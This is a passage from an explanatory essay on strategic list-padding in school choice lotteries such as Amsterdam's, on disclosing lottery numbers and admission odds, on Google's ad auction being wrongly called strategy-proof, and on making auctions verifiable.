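In the middle column, the number of parents who chose a false list rose from 28 to 60 after they saw that gaming was risky and gained little. Mild gaming nearly tripled. The number who chose the aggressive list fell only from eight to six, but there was little aggressive gaming to deter in the first place. These results don't support Tasnim and colleagues' conclusion that transparency may reduce harmful gaming by making its risks clear.

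The survey can't show how much of this increase came from the odds. Every parent saw the three versions in the same order, and some may have changed their answer because they were asked again with new information. Parents had also read in the instructions that misreporting might help, so even the first column doesn't show what they would do if nobody mentioned gaming. The choices were hypothetical, and anyone who finished could enter a prize draw, whatever they answered. More than half of the parents had a master's degree or a doctorate, so the survey provides little evidence about the families who, according to OCO, don't game the system.

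The 90 percent chance was deliberately unrealistic. In earlier simulations with Amsterdam data, false lists improved the result for only 1 to 2 percent of students. But those simulations and the survey's probabilities were both based on a rank-minimising mechanism, while Amsterdam combines DA with a guarantee. The real gain from padding a list there could therefore be larger or smaller.

The paper also tests a model in which parents weigh the hope of getting the top school against the fear of getting no place. This model fits the answers better than two standard theories of choice under risk, but that is a weak test because both theories fit exactly as well as guessing each list a third of the time. Neither income nor education was a statistically significant predictor of parents' attitude to risk.

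The clearest result is that far more parents chose the aggressive list once the odds made it look safe. Publishing accurate odds might therefore discourage gaming where it seldom helps families, but it would encourage gaming where it helps them a lot. The odds would also go out of date if many families acted on them.

### Capped lists and lottery numbers

Limits on list length make DA manipulable and are a much more common weakness than Amsterdam's guarantee. A family that uses a slot on a capped list for a school that rejects it loses the chance to list another school. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (Huang and Zhang, 2025) cites a review of 149 countries, which found that only Chile combined a centralised strategy-proof mechanism with unlimited lists for primary schools. Only a few other countries did so for secondary or higher education.

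Huang and Zhang propose telling students their lottery numbers before they rank schools. In their simplest example, two students compete for schools A and B, which have one seat each. A lottery decides who has priority, and each student may list only one school. Each student values A at 10, B at 4 and no place at 0. If the numbers are secret, listing A gives each student an even chance of 10, worth 5 on average, which is better than a certain 4 from listing B. Both therefore list A, one gets no place and the seat at B stays empty.

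| | Numbers secret | Numbers known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Student with the better number | Lists A, gets 10 | Lists A, gets 10 |
| Student with the worse number | Lists A, gets 0 | Lists B, gets 4 |
| Average for each student before the draw | 5 | 7 |

The two students still have an equal chance of getting A, and both get a place. The information leads the student with the worse number to leave her favourite school off her list, which makes the list less truthful but improves her result.

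A lottery number is less informative when schools also give priority to neighbours, because a student can't tell how many people with worse numbers will still go ahead of her. For this case, Huang and Zhang suggest that the authority also publish how many students in each neighbourhood drew each number or better. In their laboratory experiments, revealing lottery numbers raised the share of students with a place and the average payoff. Adding the neighbourhood figures improved results further when neighbours had priority.

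New York City used to limit high school lists to 12 programmes, and in 2021 and 2022 about 7 percent of applicants, or around 5,000 students, had no place after the main round. The city at first refused to reveal lottery numbers. Parents campaigned under the state's freedom of information law, and the city agreed to give out the numbers on request after admissions. Since the 2022–23 season it has revealed them before families apply. In the 2024–25 season it removed the limit and added an icon beside each programme that shows whether the student's chance of getting in is low, medium or high. The icon takes account of the student's lottery number and the previous year's admissions.

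Once students can list every programme they like, their lottery numbers no longer affect which list is best, and disclosing the numbers might do harm. In the Berlin experiment on confidence, students in the middle of the ranking made more costly mistakes under DA after they learned their rank. An icon that shows a low chance of admission could likewise lead a family to leave out a school that would have admitted their child.

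Huang and Zhang still see a use for showing families their odds of admission, because few families know enough schools to fill a long list. Under New York's old cap of 12 programmes, about 62 percent of applicants listed fewer. Chilean families list only three schools on average, and many overestimate their chances. When researchers warned families with short lists that they might not get a place, some added schools. The odds can therefore help families decide how many more schools to look for. An authority that shows the odds should also explain that a low chance at a school is a reason to add others below it, not to remove it.

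### What officials tell families to do

When a cap limits how many schools a family can list, the family should still rank the schools it lists in its true order, because DA treats any unlisted school as one the family does not want. The only strategic decision is which schools to include. A family with poor chances at its favourites should save a position for a school that is likely to admit its child.

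School authorities in Washington DC and Chicago have told families to rank schools honestly. Under deferred acceptance, this advice is complete if families can list every school they would accept. If they can't, they most need advice on which schools to list, because a family that lists only popular schools, even in its honest order, may end up without a place.

Germany's clearinghouse for university places told top applicants how to shorten their lists. Before a reform in 2020, it filled places in popular subjects such as medicine in stages, starting with a quota for applicants with the best school grades. Anyone who won a place in this first stage took no part in the later ones. An applicant who listed her second choice in the first stage could therefore get it and lose her chance of winning her favourite later, which she could avoid by listing only her favourite.

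The clearinghouse's advice let applicants without well-informed friends or teachers use the same strategy as everyone else. They still had to judge whether they were strong enough to get into their favourite later. Hermstrüwer's results for the Boston mechanism suggest that many people struggle to use such advice.

### Assurances that were false

Organisers sometimes give wrong assurances without meaning to deceive. When Google began selling advertisements by auction, it wrongly claimed the auction was strategy-proof, and said its format used Nobel Prize-winning theory to remove "that feeling you've paid too much". Li thinks the false claim of strategy-proofness was a genuine mistake.

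The mistake was easy to make because Google's auction resembled a second-price auction. Advertisers bid an amount per click. The highest bidder got the best position on the page, the second-highest bidder got the second position, and each paid the bid of the advertiser just below. With only one position, this would have been an ordinary second-price auction.

Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80. A click is worth $10 to you, and your two rivals bid $8 and $2.

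| Your bid per click | Position | Price per click | Your total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Top | $8 | $200 |
| $5 | Second | $2 | $640 |

Your menu is the top position at $8 or the second position, with slightly fewer clicks, at $2. You prefer the second, but bidding your value gets you the top position.

When the clearinghouse for American medical graduates gave the wrong assurance mentioned earlier, it was running a version of DA in which hospitals made the offers. That version is not strategy-proof for applicants.

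Outside economists found these errors by studying how the mechanisms worked, which an advertiser or a medical student could not have done by reading the assurance. In Amsterdam, van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek could explain the guarantee's weakness to the school boards within two years because they knew the rules and had the lists. An authority that hides its rules or data to prevent gaming also makes it harder for outsiders to correct its mistakes.

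### Checking that the operator follows the rule

A correct description of the rule doesn't show that the operator follows it. Amsterdam runs its lottery in front of a notary, city officials and independent witnesses, including parents and OCO. The software supplier signs a declaration that the program follows the agreed procedure, and staff compare a sample of the data in the program with families' applications. These precautions make it hard for anyone to alter the results after the draw, but the witnesses can't see what the program is doing, so they have to rely on the supplier's declaration.

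Publishing school cutoffs would let families check part of the result themselves. Suppose a pupil drew lottery number 3,000, where 1 is the best, and was placed at her fourth choice. If the worst numbers admitted to her first three choices were 900, 1,400 and 2,200, she could see that her number was too high for all three. Next year's parents could also use the cutoffs to see which schools are hard to get into. The school boards withhold cutoffs to discourage gaming, but this also prevents families from making this check.

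The guarantee complicates the check even when cutoffs are public. OSVO acknowledges in its rules that a pupil with a bad lottery number may get a higher choice than a pupil with a better one. After the 2024 lottery, parents asked OCO why a child with a worse number got into a school that had rejected theirs. Publishing separate cutoffs for the ordinary and extra seats would help answer that question.

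Auctions are harder to check because bidders usually don't know each other's bids, so a dishonest seller in a second-price auction can invent one. Akbarpour and Li's theorem, mentioned earlier, is part of a wider trade-off. An auction designed to earn the seller as much as possible from one object can have any two of the following properties, but not all three.

| Auction | Everyone submits one sealed bid | Strategy-proof | Seller can't gain by cheating undetected |
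|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the seller can't raise the price by inventing a bid, because the winner pays their own bid. A seller who wants both honest bids and bidders' trust has to run an ascending auction, which is slower.

Cryptography could reduce this trade-off. Bidders could post locked copies of their bids on a public board before the seller opens any of them, so the seller could not add a fake bid after seeing the highest real one. The seller could still add a fake bid beforehand, but would have to guess the amount and might end up buying its own object.

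Other proposals use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A seller that wants to keep secret the lowest price it will accept could publish a locked copy of its pricing rule and prove that the rule is strategy-proof. After the auction, it could prove that the price came from that rule, still without unlocking the copy. If Google had tried to produce such a proof for its advertising auction, it would have failed and might have noticed its mistake.

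Few bidders, and even fewer parents, could check a proof like this themselves. The rest would have to trust software or an expert, though they could choose one independent of the operator. The proof also wouldn't help someone who doesn't see why strategy-proofness makes an honest report safe.

### Whether to keep a known weakness quiet

The best argument for keeping quiet about Amsterdam's guarantee is that publicity would not create more seats at popular schools. Suppose ten pupils with bad lottery numbers would each get their eighth choice from a truthful list, and their favorite schools have a total of four extra seats. If two families know the trick, their children may take two of those seats. If all ten families use it, at most four children get one. The other six have given up their eighth choice, and the boards have to negotiate places for them at schools that are already full. Publicity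 would give all ten pupils an equal chance but leave some of them worse off than if nobody had known.

Secrecy would protect these families equally only if nobody learned the trick. OCO's experience suggests that better-educated parents learn it first, so official silence mainly keeps it from the others. Withholding the cutoffs doesn't hide the trick from parents who already know it, but it makes them less certain that it will work. That may deter some of them. The rest have to guess which schools will be full, which may be why some of the lists backfired.

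Publishing the data would not make families equal, though. In Basteck and Mantovani's experiment, such data helped many people but did not close the earnings gap between more and less able participants. Some families would need help using the figures, and others would be better off ignoring them.

As a compromise, OCO explains openly how the lottery works and strongly advises parents not to list schools they don't want. This is more honest than silence, but OCO's evidence for the advice is one-sided, since parents are more likely to call a helpdesk when a strategic list fails than when it succeeds. Nobody has published a count of how many padded lists in Amsterdam helped and how many did harm. Researchers with the submitted lists and lottery numbers could estimate this by taking the lists that look padded, replacing the padding with schools that still had room, and rerunning the lottery.

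It is harder to justify telling families that truthful ranking is optimal when it isn't. This harms the families who believe the authority, and those who distrust it may do better. If families find out, they may also stop believing similar assurances in places where truthful ranking is safe.

Changing the rule would avoid much of the problem. The schools could offer the extra 4 percent of seats in the ordinary lottery instead of holding them for pupils who miss out on a place. Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek calculated that this much extra capacity would have reduced the share of pupils without a place in 2017 from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. For the rest, they suggest giving every Amsterdam pupil priority at her nearest school, which could replace the guarantee without rewarding anyone for padding a list. In simulations with 2016 data, this left almost no Amsterdam pupils in the pre-university track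 without a place, but the share who got their first choice fell from 81.3 to 77.9 percent.
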